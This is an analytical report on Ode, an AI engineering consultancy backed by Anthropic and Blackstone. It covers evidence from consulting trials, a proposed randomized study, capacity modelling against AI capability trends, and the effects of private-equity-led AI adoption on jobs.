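Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) ran the best-known trial of this kind, *Does Management Matter?*, at 17 mid-sized textile firms near Mumbai, with a few hundred employees each. Consultants from a large international firm spent a month assessing all 20 plants in the experiment. They then spent four more months at 14 plants chosen at random, helping managers adopt practices from a list of 38, such as recording the cause of each defect, maintaining machines on a schedule and tracking stock. The six control plants got only the assessment.

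The plants that received the full programme raised the share of these practices they used by about 38 percentage points, compared with 12 points at the control plants. Productivity at the plants in the full programme rose by 17% in the first year. The researchers estimated the extra profit at around $300,000 per plant each year. The firms received the consulting free, but it would have cost about $250,000 at market prices.

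The control plants are relevant to Ode because their managers were also told what was wrong. Those plants changed much less than the plants that received months of help after the assessment. Rodney Zemmel of Blackstone made a similar point when he said that lasting value from AI depends on execution.

*The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises* (Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar, 2018) reports on a trial with 432 smaller firms in the Mexican state of Puebla. Of these, 150 were chosen at random and offered a year of heavily subsidised consulting. A consultant visited for about four hours a week and worked on whatever the owner most needed, often marketing, accounts or planning. Productivity and return on assets rose in the group that received the offer. Five years later, those firms employed about 50% more people than those in the control group.

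Only a little over half of the 150 companies took up the consulting, although they had to pay only a fraction of the price. This suggests that owners often don't recognise useful help. A private-equity owner that pushes its managers to try Ode might overcome that reluctance, with good or bad results.

### How far those results apply to AI

The two trials make it plausible that outsiders can raise a company's profits by working inside it for months. Bloom and his colleagues concluded that the Indian firms had missed profitable changes mainly because they didn't know about them or doubted they would work. Many mid-sized companies are probably in the same position with AI.

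But the Indian plants had a lot of room for improvement. Some had broken machines and heaps of unsorted yarn. An American company that Blackstone has owned for three years has probably already made the easy improvements. The consultants in India also used methods that had been standard in other countries for decades. Ode's engineers build something partly new for each client, using an AI model that may change before they finish, so more of their projects are likely to fail.

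The price also differs, because the researchers or the government paid for most of the consulting in both trials. A company that pays Ode a few million dollars needs a much larger gain to profit from the project, but it may put more effort in because it has paid.

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) went back to the Indian firms nine years later for *Do Management Interventions Last?*. The plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors were too busy, but they were still clearly ahead of the control plants. An AI system may last longer because software keeps running after the manager who backed it leaves. It may also fail sooner. A stock record still works if nobody updates it for a month, but a tool that drafts insurance requests can go wrong as soon as an insurer changes its form.

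### Trials of help with AI

The largest recent trial involved 515 fast-growing start-ups. Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning published the results in March 2026 as *Mapping AI into Production*. All the companies received access to leading AI models, credits to use them and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. The researchers also gave 255 randomly chosen companies case studies and workshops on how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. The remaining 260 attended workshops on general business topics.

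The companies that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. The researchers say the others were held back by the "mapping problem", the need to discover where AI is valuable in a company's own work.

Most of the revenue gain went to the top tenth of companies, so the average doesn't show what a typical company gained. For example, if 90 out of 100 start-ups kept earning $1,000 each while the top ten went from $20,000 to $46,000 each, average revenue would be 1.9 times as high. The sums were also small. One of the trial's success stories went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme.

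*AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), the trial's registration, named three main outcomes in advance: the number of AI uses, an index of the company's progress and whether it survived. Revenue was a secondary outcome. Researchers who measure many outcomes will sometimes find a large effect by chance, so the increase in AI uses is firmer evidence than the revenue figure.

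This trial supports Ode's practice of starting each project by working out where Claude could help most, because that kind of search seems to have helped the start-ups. However, the start-ups received no engineers to build anything for them. If a few workshops can produce much of the benefit, a client might not need a project costing millions.

A hospital group is probably more like the Indian plants, where advice without further help achieved little, than like a start-up, whose founders can quickly change how the whole company works. It has old systems, privacy rules and hundreds of employees with settled routines. This comparison is a judgement that no trial has tested on mid-sized companies.

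London ran a trial called "Grow with AI" for shops, restaurants and hotels. Some firms could attend events where they met suppliers, others got a caseworker and a voucher, and a control group received only written information. Valero, Riom and Oliveira Cunha report in *Lessons from the implementation and evaluation of the Greater London Authority* that both kinds of help seemed to get firms to take more steps towards adopting AI, but the organisers couldn't recruit enough firms for a reliable estimate. Smaller companies may have been too busy to take part, which would also make it harder to sell to them.

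Two trials may provide more evidence. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab is running a randomised trial of whether access to AI tools, or support with implementing them, helps smaller firms. *Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs* is the registration of a Czech trial of AI workshops that was due to end in February 2026. Neither trial has known results, and both offer much lighter help than a team of engineers who stay for months.

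An earlier trial in Kenya is mainly of historical interest, because models have improved greatly since then and an adviser on a phone is very different from a system that does part of the work. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave some of 640 small-business owners an adviser on WhatsApp based on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and gave the others a standard business guide. The adviser had no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. Owners who had been doing well before the trial fared better with it than those who had been struggling, perhaps because they could tell which advice to follow.

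*AI adoption, productivity and employment*, which compares European firms that use AI with similar ones that don't, estimates that adopting AI raises output per worker by 4% on average in the short run. Medium-sized and large firms gain the most, and spending on software, data and staff training helps. If the estimate is right, mid-sized companies are a sensible group of customers for Ode. But the study doesn't show whether firms that hired outsiders gained more than firms that relied on their own staff.

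*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also finds that US firms using AI more broadly tend to do better commercially. This is only a correlation. Successful firms have more money to spend on AI, so the success may have come first.

### What Ode could measure now

Ode has published only descriptions of individual projects, such as the agent said to cut LogicGate's set-up time from 120 days to 90, and it naturally publicises its successes. It has given no comparison with similar companies or customers that didn't have this help. If LogicGate's other improvements would have reduced the time to 100 days anyway, Ode's agent saved 10 days, not 30. Companies also tend to call for help when a process is going unusually badly, and some of those problems would have eased without it.

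Some of Ode's clients could produce much better evidence at little cost by running randomized experiments. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of them at a large online retailer, which randomly assigned millions of users and products to versions of its service with or without an AI feature. The effect on sales ranged from nothing detectable to 16.3%, depending on the feature and on how well the retailer was already doing that job. A single success story from this company could therefore have reflected a large effect or no detectable one.

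PointClickCare could do something similar with the authorisation tools Ode is building, by switching them on first for a randomly chosen half of the nursing homes that want them. It could then compare how long authorisations take, how often insurers refuse them and how often staff correct a draft. With thousands of care providers on its platform, it could get a clear answer within months about whether the tools work, though not about whether it needed Ode to build them.

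### A study that would settle the question

The best place to test Ode itself is among the companies owned by one large investor. Blackstone, for example, could randomly choose which of its willing companies use Ode first and compare them with those still waiting, a design researchers call a staggered introduction.

The number of companies needed depends on what the researchers measure. By the usual standards, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of companies in each group is then roughly:

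n = 2 × (2.8 × *s* / *d*)²

Here *s* is how much the measure normally varies between companies from one year to the next (its standard deviation), and *d* is the smallest effect worth detecting.

In the earlier invented example, Ode's system adds $1.7 million, or 8.5%, to a company's EBITDA of $20 million. If yearly changes in EBITDA typically vary by 20%, the study would need about 87 companies in each group. If only a third of the saving lasted, the effect on EBITDA would be under 2%, and the study would need more than 1,800 companies in each group, which is more than any private-equity firm owns.

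The cost of the process that Ode worked on would be a much better measure. If the process cost $8 million a year and the system saved $2 million, that would be a 25% saving. With the same 20% variation, 10 companies in each group would be enough to detect it. A study with 40 in each group could detect a saving of 12.5%, half of what the company hoped for. Ode has enough engineers for about 40 clients at a time, so a study of this size is realistic.

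Ode could start the study by assessing all the companies, as the consultants did in India. Each company would choose one process to improve and record its current cost and error rate before the draw. Otherwise Ode could try several processes and report only the best result.

The study would be far more informative with a third group of 40 companies that got Claude accounts and workshops like those in the start-up trial, but no engineers. If they did almost as well as Ode's clients, their main problem had been not knowing where to use AI. If they made little progress while Ode's clients cut their costs, the backers would have good evidence that a lack of engineers had held these companies back. A fourth group with the same budget to spend on any supplier could show whether Ode is better than its competitors, but would bring the total to 160 companies.

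Some companies in the waiting group would hire KPMG or build their own tools. The researchers should keep them in the comparison, because the study is meant to compare Ode with what companies would have done without it. A harder problem is that managers might postpone their own projects while they waited a year for Ode, which would make Ode look better than it is. The researchers could check for this by asking each company about its plans before the draw.

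Waiting also limits how long the comparison can last. If the second group got its engineers after a year, the study could show a first-year saving but not whether it lasted until the owner sold the company. Keeping the workshop group without engineers for three years would solve this, but an owner that believed in Ode would be reluctant to do so.

Blackstone and Ode would gain from a good result, so independent researchers would need to run the study, register the measures beforehand and have the right to publish whatever they found. They could report percentages without revealing any company's accounts. The results would apply less well to companies with no owner pressing their managers to make the project work.

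## Can the company grow, and will better models replace its engineers?

Ode had about 100 engineers when it took its name in July. If they worked in teams of four and each project took four months, Ode could run 25 projects at once and finish 75 a year. At that rate, Ode would need more than three and a half years to do one project for each of Blackstone's roughly 275 companies, even with no other clients.

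The Journal counted roughly 160 engineers in August, and the same work would take that many about 2.3 years. The job site Simplify lists Ode as having 51 to 200 employees, which fits both headcounts.

Four is a realistic team size, but four months may be too short. According to a machine-written summary of TechCrunch's *Inside Ode with Anthropic* (2026), Ode aims to have something in use that brings measurable value within three to six months, and the work can continue after that. At $300 an hour, four engineers working for four months (about 2,700 hours) would cost about $800,000. LogicGate paid a few million dollars, so its project probably took longer or needed more people, unless Ode charges far more than $300 an hour.

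### Looking after finished systems

Anthropic said in May that the new company would support its customers over the long term. Each finished system therefore takes some engineering time away from new projects. If one engineer can look after five systems, 275 systems would occupy 55 of Ode's 160 engineers.

Suppose Ode has *N* engineers, each project takes *p* years of one engineer's work, and each finished system then needs *m* engineers. After *t* years, the number of finished systems is:

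S = (*N* / *m*) × (1 − e^(−*mt* / *p*))

For a team of four working for four months, *p* is 4/3. The number of systems cannot exceed *N* / *m*, because at that point every engineer would be doing maintenance. The table shows how long Ode would need to complete 275 projects.

| Engineers and project length | No maintenance | One engineer per five systems | One engineer per two systems |
|---|---|---|---|
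| 100 engineers, four months | 3.7 years | 5.3 years | Never; the limit is 200 systems |
| 160 engineers, three months | 1.7 years | 2.1 years | 3.9 years |
| 160 engineers, four months | 2.3 years | 2.8 years | 5.2 years |
| 160 engineers, six months | 3.4 years | 4.2 years | 7.8 years |

Blackstone's companies would have to wait longer than this, because about half of Ode's clients come from outside its investors' portfolios. Some companies will want several projects and others none. Ode could grow faster if clients maintained their own systems, which they are free to do when they own the software, but the clients Anthropic had in mind lack the staff to do it.

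### Taylor's trillion-dollar company

Chris Taylor, Ode's chief executive, told TechCrunch it was "pretty easy to imagine this as a trillion-dollar company someday" if Ode executed well, TNW reports. He gave no date, and Ode has not published its revenue.

If investors valued Ode at ten times its annual revenue, which would be generous for a services firm, it would need $100 billion in revenue a year to be worth $1 trillion. That is more than Accenture's annual revenue. If each engineer brought in $600,000, Ode would need about 167,000 of them.

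Ode could need far fewer engineers if it charged for results. Its leaders told TechCrunch that a team of four could have a $100 million effect on a business. If Ode were paid a tenth of that and each team finished three projects a year, each engineer would bring in $7.5 million a year, and Ode would need about 13,000 engineers. They would have to complete 10,000 projects a year, over 80 times what 160 engineers could manage, and those projects would have to be worth $1 trillion a year to clients. Most clients still pay fixed fees, and the best-known fee is a few million dollars, so Ode would have to become a very different business to meet Taylor's forecast.

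Taylor sees the main difficulty as growing very fast without losing quality. Suppose Ode grew from 160 engineers to 400 in one year and 1,000 in the next. At that point, 600 of the 1,000 would have been there for less than a year, so a typical team of four would have two or three newcomers, who might be excellent programmers but never have put an AI system into a hospital.

Inc. Russia reports that Ode wants to be a "scalable boutique", where small teams do custom work but evaluate it with standard methods. Standard tests would let an experienced engineer check a new team's work without repeating it. Ode is also investing in training and in parts that several projects can use.

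Ode may find it harder to hire engineers than to train them. Le Fil IA calls the shortage of engineers the main obstacle for this kind of business. Anirudh Sanga, the chief executive of Ode's competitor Hyde, says demand at Hyde has roughly doubled each month for three months. Anthropic and OpenAI both had a record number of openings for forward-deployed engineers in November, according to Mint. By the investor Tunguz's count, AI and cloud companies have committed $9.75 billion to such work within a year, including $2.5 billion from Microsoft for an organisation of 6,000 people.

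In October Anthropic committed $100 million to the Claude Frontier Academy, which is meant to train more than 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027. ITPro's *Anthropic is investing $100 million to train AI engineers* describes a course for experienced software engineers nominated by their employers. They work through a simulated project and take a practical exam, and those who pass spend 12 weeks leading a real project at their own organisation.

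The academy could eventually make hiring easier for Ode, but it may first strengthen Ode's competitors. Its first students include engineers from Accenture, Bain, Deloitte and McKinsey, who will presumably stay at those firms. A mid-sized company that trained two of its own engineers might not need Ode.

### How Palantir turned custom work into a product

A firm that sells its employees' time usually has to hire more people to grow, and its margins are modest. Accenture's revenue grew by 7% in its 2025 financial year, and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the work, was about 32%.

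Palantir also sent engineers to its clients, but it became a software company. Its 2020 prospectus shows that revenue rose 25% in 2019, to $743 million, with a gross margin of 67%. It still lost $580 million that year and had lost money every year since its founding in 2003. By 2024, according to its annual report, revenue had almost quadrupled to $2.87 billion and the gross margin was 80%.

Palantir's engineers both sold and developed its products, so they could see which needs kept recurring. For example, an engineer might write a tool for one client that matches different spellings of the same person's name. If other clients had the same problem, Palantir could build a general version into its product, and each new client would then need less custom work.

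*Forward Deployed Lock-In* (2026), by the investment firm Activant Capital, describes this process. It traces Foundry, Palantir's main platform for businesses, to patterns that engineers had found while installing an earlier product, Gotham, in hundreds of places. The early custom work was unprofitable, but Palantir learned from it what to build.

Ode can't easily copy this. Palantir owned the software its engineers improved, but Ode's clients usually own what it builds, and Anthropic owns Claude. If Ode's engineers find a common problem and Anthropic solves it in Claude, Anthropic earns the extra revenue. Ode gets only a better tool, which every other consultancy that installs Claude gets too.

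Ode can still reuse its experience and, depending on its contracts, perhaps some general code. LogicGate owns the customer-setup agent that Ode built for it, but many other software companies also take months to set up new customers, and Ode should be able to build a second agent of this kind faster than the first. Now that AI can rewrite code quickly, knowing which design works may be worth more than owning the original program.

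Activant Capital argues that Anthropic doesn't need Ode to become another Palantir, because if Ode's services lead clients to use more Claude, they only have to break even. Its example is an engineer who costs $400,000 a year and generates more than $5 million of spending on the model. That seems too high for mid-sized clients, since a team of four would have to generate $20 million a year. But the argument also works with smaller numbers. Suppose a team costs $1.6 million a year and finishes three projects that each lead to $1 million of annual spending on Claude. Anthropic would keep $1.5 million to $2.1 million of that $3 million every year at the 50% to 70% margin Activant Capital assumes, or about $2.55 million at the 85% margin WXXI News reports.

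Breaking even would be less attractive to Ode's other owners. Blackstone could still gain through the companies it owns and its Anthropic shares. Hellman & Friedman is not known to hold Anthropic shares, so it would depend on Ode's profits and on improvements at its own companies.

### How much of the engineering AI can do

AI could remove the limits on Ode's growth by doing more of the engineering. It could also remove the need for Ode.

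One way to measure AI's progress in engineering is by the length of the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, explains that AI agents seemed to struggle more with long sequences of steps than with the individual steps. METR therefore calculates a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

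The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). The time horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

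A four-month project for four engineers takes about 2,700 hours, 100 times METR's 27-hour figure. That is between six and seven doublings, so at the current pace AI would be able to complete such a project half the time in about two years, near the end of 2028. But a client would want a system that worked much more often than that. METR's figure also comes from tasks with checkable answers, while Ode's engineers often have to find out what the client needs before anyone can define a correct answer.

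OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports how often the company's agents completed real internal research tasks without help. In October they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve OpenAI's models to users. Such code has to fit into a large existing system, which may explain the lower rate. Connecting Claude to a hospital's old databases presents a similar difficulty.

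This help can be expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. If Ode's engineers used as much, a team of four would use about $800,000 of AI in four months, about what their time would cost at $300 an hour. Most of that money would probably go to Anthropic, because Ode prefers Claude. Activant Capital says Anthropic could sell Claude to Ode at cost, which independent firms would struggle to match. Neither Anthropic nor Ode has said that this happens.

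Anthropic's own engineers show how the job changes. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Engineers spend more time directing and reviewing that work. Each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, although useful results may not have grown as much.

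Other work at Anthropic has sped up much less than coding. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, code commits (saved sets of changes) per engineer rose about fivefold between December 2025 and May 2026, while deals closed per salesperson rose 1.7-fold and hires per recruiter 1.4-fold. Much of Ode's work also involves other people, for example interviewing nurses or waiting for a security department to approve access.

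That part of the job limits how much time AI can save. Suppose writing and testing code takes 40% of a project. If AI makes it five times as fast and nothing else changes, the project takes 68% as long, and each engineer can complete about 1.5 times as many projects. Even if coding took no time, an engineer could complete only 1.7 times as many. But if AI made coding five times as fast and also halved the time for everything else, perhaps by preparing interviews and reading old manuals, the project would take 38% as long and each engineer could complete 2.6 times as many.

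### Fewer engineers, or more clients for each one

Some clients may soon manage without an embedded team. An employee could describe a process to Claude, give it access to the company's records and have it build and test the system. Ode's leaders have imagined an agent that learns to do a forward-deployed engineer's job, and they told TechCrunch that AI already automates part of it. Casper's work is probably the easiest to replace, because it involves many small tasks and uses Anthropic's existing products.

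Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention* also expects embedded teams to be temporary, but for a different reason. The research firm thinks companies will employ such engineers themselves. Its example is Uber, which sent 30 of its engineers to work inside departments such as finance and legal. Uber ran 16 of these projects over two months and cut the time needed for one type of financial report from two days to ten minutes.

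Uber already had its own engineers, so it is a poor model for a community bank, but its experience shows why access to a company's software may not be enough. Its technology chief said that nobody could automate these processes from diagrams or documentation, so the engineers watched people work for two weeks at a time. Forrester likewise argues that AI agents can't read what long-serving employees know but haven't written down.

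These are good reasons to keep people involved, but those people don't have to work for Ode. The bank's own staff know its unwritten rules better than any outsider and could explain them to an AI agent. Its managers can grant the agent access, and they remain accountable to customers and regulators for mistakes, whoever built the system.

Ode's advantage is more likely to come from experience on other projects and a willingness to bear some of the risk. An engineer who has seen several authorisation systems fail may spot a problem that both Claude and the client missed. A contract can require Ode to repair the system at its own expense or lose part of its fee. Someone at Ode has to understand the work well enough to accept those terms.

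The two possibilities have different consequences for Ode's prices and staff:

| | Clients stop needing embedded teams | Each engineer serves more clients |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a routine project | Falls towards the cost of using Claude plus some advice | Falls, but clients still pay for experience and a promise to fix errors |
| Price of a difficult project | May stay high, because few such projects remain for outside engineers | May stay high, especially if the fee depends on results |
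| Ode's headcount | Shrinks once clients can do the routine work | Grows more slowly than the number of clients |
| Early sign | Clients build their second system without Ode | Clients order a second system, and Ode sends a smaller team |

Suppose Ode's 160 engineers can complete 120 projects a year and two-thirds of those are routine. If clients did the routine ones themselves, the other 40 would need only about 53 engineers. If each engineer could instead serve three times as many clients, the same staff could complete 360 projects, but Ode would need to find three times as many clients. With that many clients, its revenue would rise by half if the price of a project fell by half, and stay the same if the price fell by two-thirds.

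Hyde already sells something closer to the smaller team, with two engineers working for four weeks. That takes about a ninth of the working time of four engineers over four months. If Ode could work that quickly, its 160 engineers could serve all of Blackstone's companies in a little over three months. But Hyde's projects may be simpler, and its platform may already do some of the work.

Over the next year or two, mid-sized companies seem more likely to need smaller teams of outside engineers than none at all, because most have little experience judging AI systems. Anthropic's hiring offers some support for this, since its technical staff kept growing while Claude took over most of the coding. But juniors fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires, and Anthropic had unusual reasons to hire because its revenue was growing extraordinarily fast. If METR's trend continues, routine projects could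 need very few outside engineers by 2028, well before Ode could approach the size Taylor imagines.

### If new versions of Claude arrive more slowly

Ode's partners promoted it partly as a way to keep up with rapid changes in Claude. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until its filters against misuse improve.

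A short pause in new model releases should do Ode little harm. Its clients are still learning to use the models they have, and a system that fills in insurance forms may not need a better one. Most of the obstacles in such a project, including old databases and unwritten rules, would remain with a new Claude model.

Slower releases would also reduce maintenance. Suppose an engineer needs three days to test and adjust each system after a new model comes out. With 275 systems and monthly releases, this would take about 45 full-time engineers. With a release every three months, it would take about 15, and the other 30 could complete more than 20 four-month projects a year. Clients can often stay on an older model for a while, so the saving might be smaller.

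If Claude changed only once or twice a year, Ode's early knowledge of Anthropic's plans would be a weaker selling point, because other consultancies would have time to catch up. Clients would also have less reason to pay for continuous support. If a competitor released a much better model between Claude releases, Ode could use it under its Claude-first policy, but clients might wonder why they had hired a company so closely tied to Anthropic.

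Restricted access could help Ode instead. Anthropic might let selected customers use a model it considered too risky for general release, and could require trusted engineers to install it. Ode would be an obvious candidate for that work, though Anthropic has announced no such arrangement. The pause may also give Ode's engineers more time before Claude can do most of their work, but only if other AI developers slow down too.

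## Will the savings come from jobs?

Wages are usually the largest cost in the office work that Ode's systems take over. If a system halves the time a claims department needs and nothing else changes, the company still pays the same people and saves almost nothing. It profits only if it employs fewer people than it otherwise would, or gets more work from the ones it has.

### Why critics expect job cuts

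Nine days after the partners announced the company, the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, a campaign group, warned in *AI partnerships at PE firms could put millions of jobs at risk* (2026) that such deals were "potentially accelerating job cuts". It argues that private-equity owners already face pressure from investors and lenders to raise profits quickly, and have often done so through layoffs and closures. It lists 71 large American companies under private-equity ownership, with almost 2 million employees between them. That total is a headcount, not a forecast of job losses. Each company has more than 7,000 employees, so most are probably larger than the businesses Ode was meant to serve. Many of the staff work in shops such as PetSmart.

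Some private-equity firms do look for staff work that AI could take over. Foley & Lardner's *AI, Automation, and Robotics Are Reshaping Value Creation for Private Equity* cites a partner at one mid-market firm who said it begins each major new purchase by asking what share of employees do repetitive mental work that an AI agent could do. Vista, which is not an Ode investor, expected AI to let it cut staff by up to a third or expand without hiring, according to InvestmentNews' *$100B PE giant Vista Equity plots job cuts* (2025). The jobs Vista mentioned, such as junior analysts and investor-relations staff, seem to be mainly in its own offices.

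*Nearly Two-thirds Of Private Equity Firms Replace Portfolio Company CEOs* (2026), a survey by the consultancy AlixPartners, draws on 427 responses from investors and executives. Four in ten companies under private-equity ownership expected AI to eliminate more than 10% of jobs. The investors put more emphasis on growth, while the executives worried more about margins and debt, which doesn't fit the usual picture of owners who demand cuts and managers who resist them. Still, 65% of the investment firms reported a change of chief executive while they owned a company, and a chief executive who fears being replaced may well choose the quickest saving.

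### The backers' answer

The optimistic case is that AI takes over tedious tasks, staff move to better work and the company grows. In Anthropic's medical example, clinicians would spend fewer hours on forms and could see more patients. Chamberlain also plans to bring in new revenue with its "digital doorman". The Private Equity Stakeholder Project pointed out that the launch announcements did not discuss the effect on clients' employees.

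Anthropic and Blackstone, two of Ode's founders, support RAISE US, an organisation that helps American workers adapt to AI. In the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026), Stephen Schwarzman of Blackstone calls training and retraining "essential to building the capabilities needed for the future". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wants tools to "see and deal with" AI's "potential disruptions". Ravi Kumar S, who runs Cognizant, a Claude partner, is more optimistic and expects AI to create "significantly more jobs of the future".

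Anthropic's forecasts are closer to the critics' view. Its chief executive, Amodei, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, according to the Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025). In September 2026 the company outlined three levels of disruption to the American job market. In *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, Jassem (2026) gives a four-year period for that loss.

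Torsten Slok, an economist at Apollo, an investor in Ode, is sceptical of such warnings. Fortune (2026) reports that he asked "where is the AI jobs crisis?" and blamed young people's trouble finding work on a job market with little hiring or firing.

### Employment after buyouts

The best evidence on how private-equity owners affect employment predates generative AI. In *The (Heterogeneous) Economic Effects of Private Equity Buyouts*, Davis, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025) identified about 9,800 American buyouts between 1980 and 2013. For their main analysis, they followed roughly 3,600 of the companies for two years and compared each with companies of similar size and age in the same industry that private-equity firms never bought.

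The effect depended on who sold the company:

| Seller | Change in employment relative to similar companies | The same, without later acquisitions and sales of businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stock-market investors | −11.9% | −10.6% |
| Private owners | +14.9% | +4.7% |
| Another private-equity firm | +10.6% | +6.6% |
| A larger company selling a division | −0.2% | −5.3% |

The last column better shows whether a company created jobs. If a company with 100 employees buys a competitor with 15, its workforce grows by 15% although nobody has a new job. Excluding such acquisitions removes about two-thirds of the growth at companies bought from private owners. Across all buyouts, the effect on employment was under 2% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

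The Private Equity Stakeholder Project claims that buyouts cause significant job losses, citing a 2019 study by researchers at Harvard and Chicago that appears to be an earlier version of the same work. *The Economic Effects of Private Equity Buyouts* (Davis, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2019) found that employment fell 13% after buyouts of listed companies but rose 13% after buyouts of privately held ones, and the group left out the rise.

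The losses are still important because listed companies had 36% of the employees in the main analysis, though they made up only about one in seven of the buyouts. Davis and colleagues also found lasting differences between private-equity firms, so an average is a poor guide to Blackstone or Hellman & Friedman.

Revenue per worker rose by an estimated 7.6% relative to similar companies, though the estimate is imprecise. More than 80% of that gain came from higher revenue and the rest from smaller workforces. Higher prices alone can raise revenue, but a 2022 study by Fracassi and colleagues, which the paper cites, found that retail and consumer-goods companies grew after buyouts by adding products and locations.

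These results weaken the claim that private-equity owners always cut jobs. Employment usually grew at companies that one private-equity firm sold to another, as happened when Blackstone bought Citrin Cooperman. But the study measures what happened after a change of owner, at a time when software could do far less office work. An owner that used to expand a company by hiring may now be able to expand it without adding staff.

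### AI and white-collar jobs

The United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if they had kept growing at their 2005 to 2019 pace. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) takes this figure from a November report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the report, this is because companies have stopped filling posts.

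The size of the gap depends on the trend used to measure it. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* used growth from 2015 to 2019 and found twice as many missing jobs. The November report warns that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap, so it would be wrong to attribute all 1.5 million jobs to AI.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records and found no general loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in less exposed ones, leaving the exposed group 19% behind. This gap again came mainly from reduced hiring, and experienced workers had no comparable gap. The losses were concentrated where people use AI to do a task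 for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it to help with their own work.

The researchers don't claim to have proved AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some trends began before most people used generative AI. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a working paper from the U.S. Census Bureau, finds a similar pattern in official records. Employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell 12% in the most exposed industries over ten quarters. The paper estimates that changes in interest-rate policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

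The more important question for Ode's clients is whether companies that adopt AI then employ fewer people than those that don't, and studies disagree. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) summarises work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell sharply at companies that adopted AI while senior employment hardly changed. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no connection between employment and whether an employer encouraged the use of AI. Semafor cites a study by Ramp in which companies that used AI increased their staff by 10.2% over two years. This is only a correlation, so those companies might have hired the same people anyway.

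Evidence from job advertisements is also more encouraging. The University of Maryland's *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (2026) analyses 155 million advertisements and finds no link between AI adoption and falling demand for workers. Entry-level posts rose to 12.6% of all advertisements in 2025. The November report, however, found that the entry-level share had fallen below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, though not in the economy as a whole. The two results cover different periods and may both be right.

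Companies can also save on pay without cutting jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), an Apollo study that uses Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, found no detectable effect on employment. But real wage growth was 6.7% lower in highly exposed occupations after 2023. The study puts the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found that the change so far has been mostly in jobs, not base pay. The difference may be partly because Apollo's averages combine all ages, which could hide a fall in employment among young workers. Even on Apollo's figures, some of the savings come from employees' pay.

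According to Boesler's *US starting to witness heavy job losses in occupations exposed to AI*, the number of customer service representatives fell by 4.8% in the year to May 2025, and the number of general secretaries fell by 1.8%. The number of medical secretaries, who do much of the paperwork that Ode wants to automate for health-care providers, grew quickly because health care was growing. In a growing business, an AI system could slow hiring for years before anyone lost a job.

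### One project, three results

Suppose a company handles insurance authorisations for medical practices. Its 100 employees each cost $60,000 a year and together process 200,000 requests a year. If Ode's system cut the staff time per request by a fifth, 80 people could do the same work, or 100 could handle 250,000 requests.

The company could lay off 20 people at once, with severance pay of $15,000 each. It could instead stop replacing people who leave, which would bring it down to 80 employees in two years if ten leave each year. Or it could keep all 100 and look for more customers. Suppose this brings in 10,000 extra requests in the first year, 30,000 in the second and 50,000 in the third, and each adds $40 to profit.

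| | Layoffs | Unfilled vacancies | Higher output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees in the third year | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Extra profit in the first year | $0.9 million | $0.3 million | $0.4 million |
| Extra profit in the third year | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $2.0 million |
| Ode's bonus at 30% of first-year payroll savings | $360,000 | $90,000 | none |
| Ode's bonus at 30% of extra first-year profit | $270,000 | $90,000 | $120,000 |
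| Ode's bonus at 30% of extra third-year profit | $360,000 | $360,000 | $600,000 |

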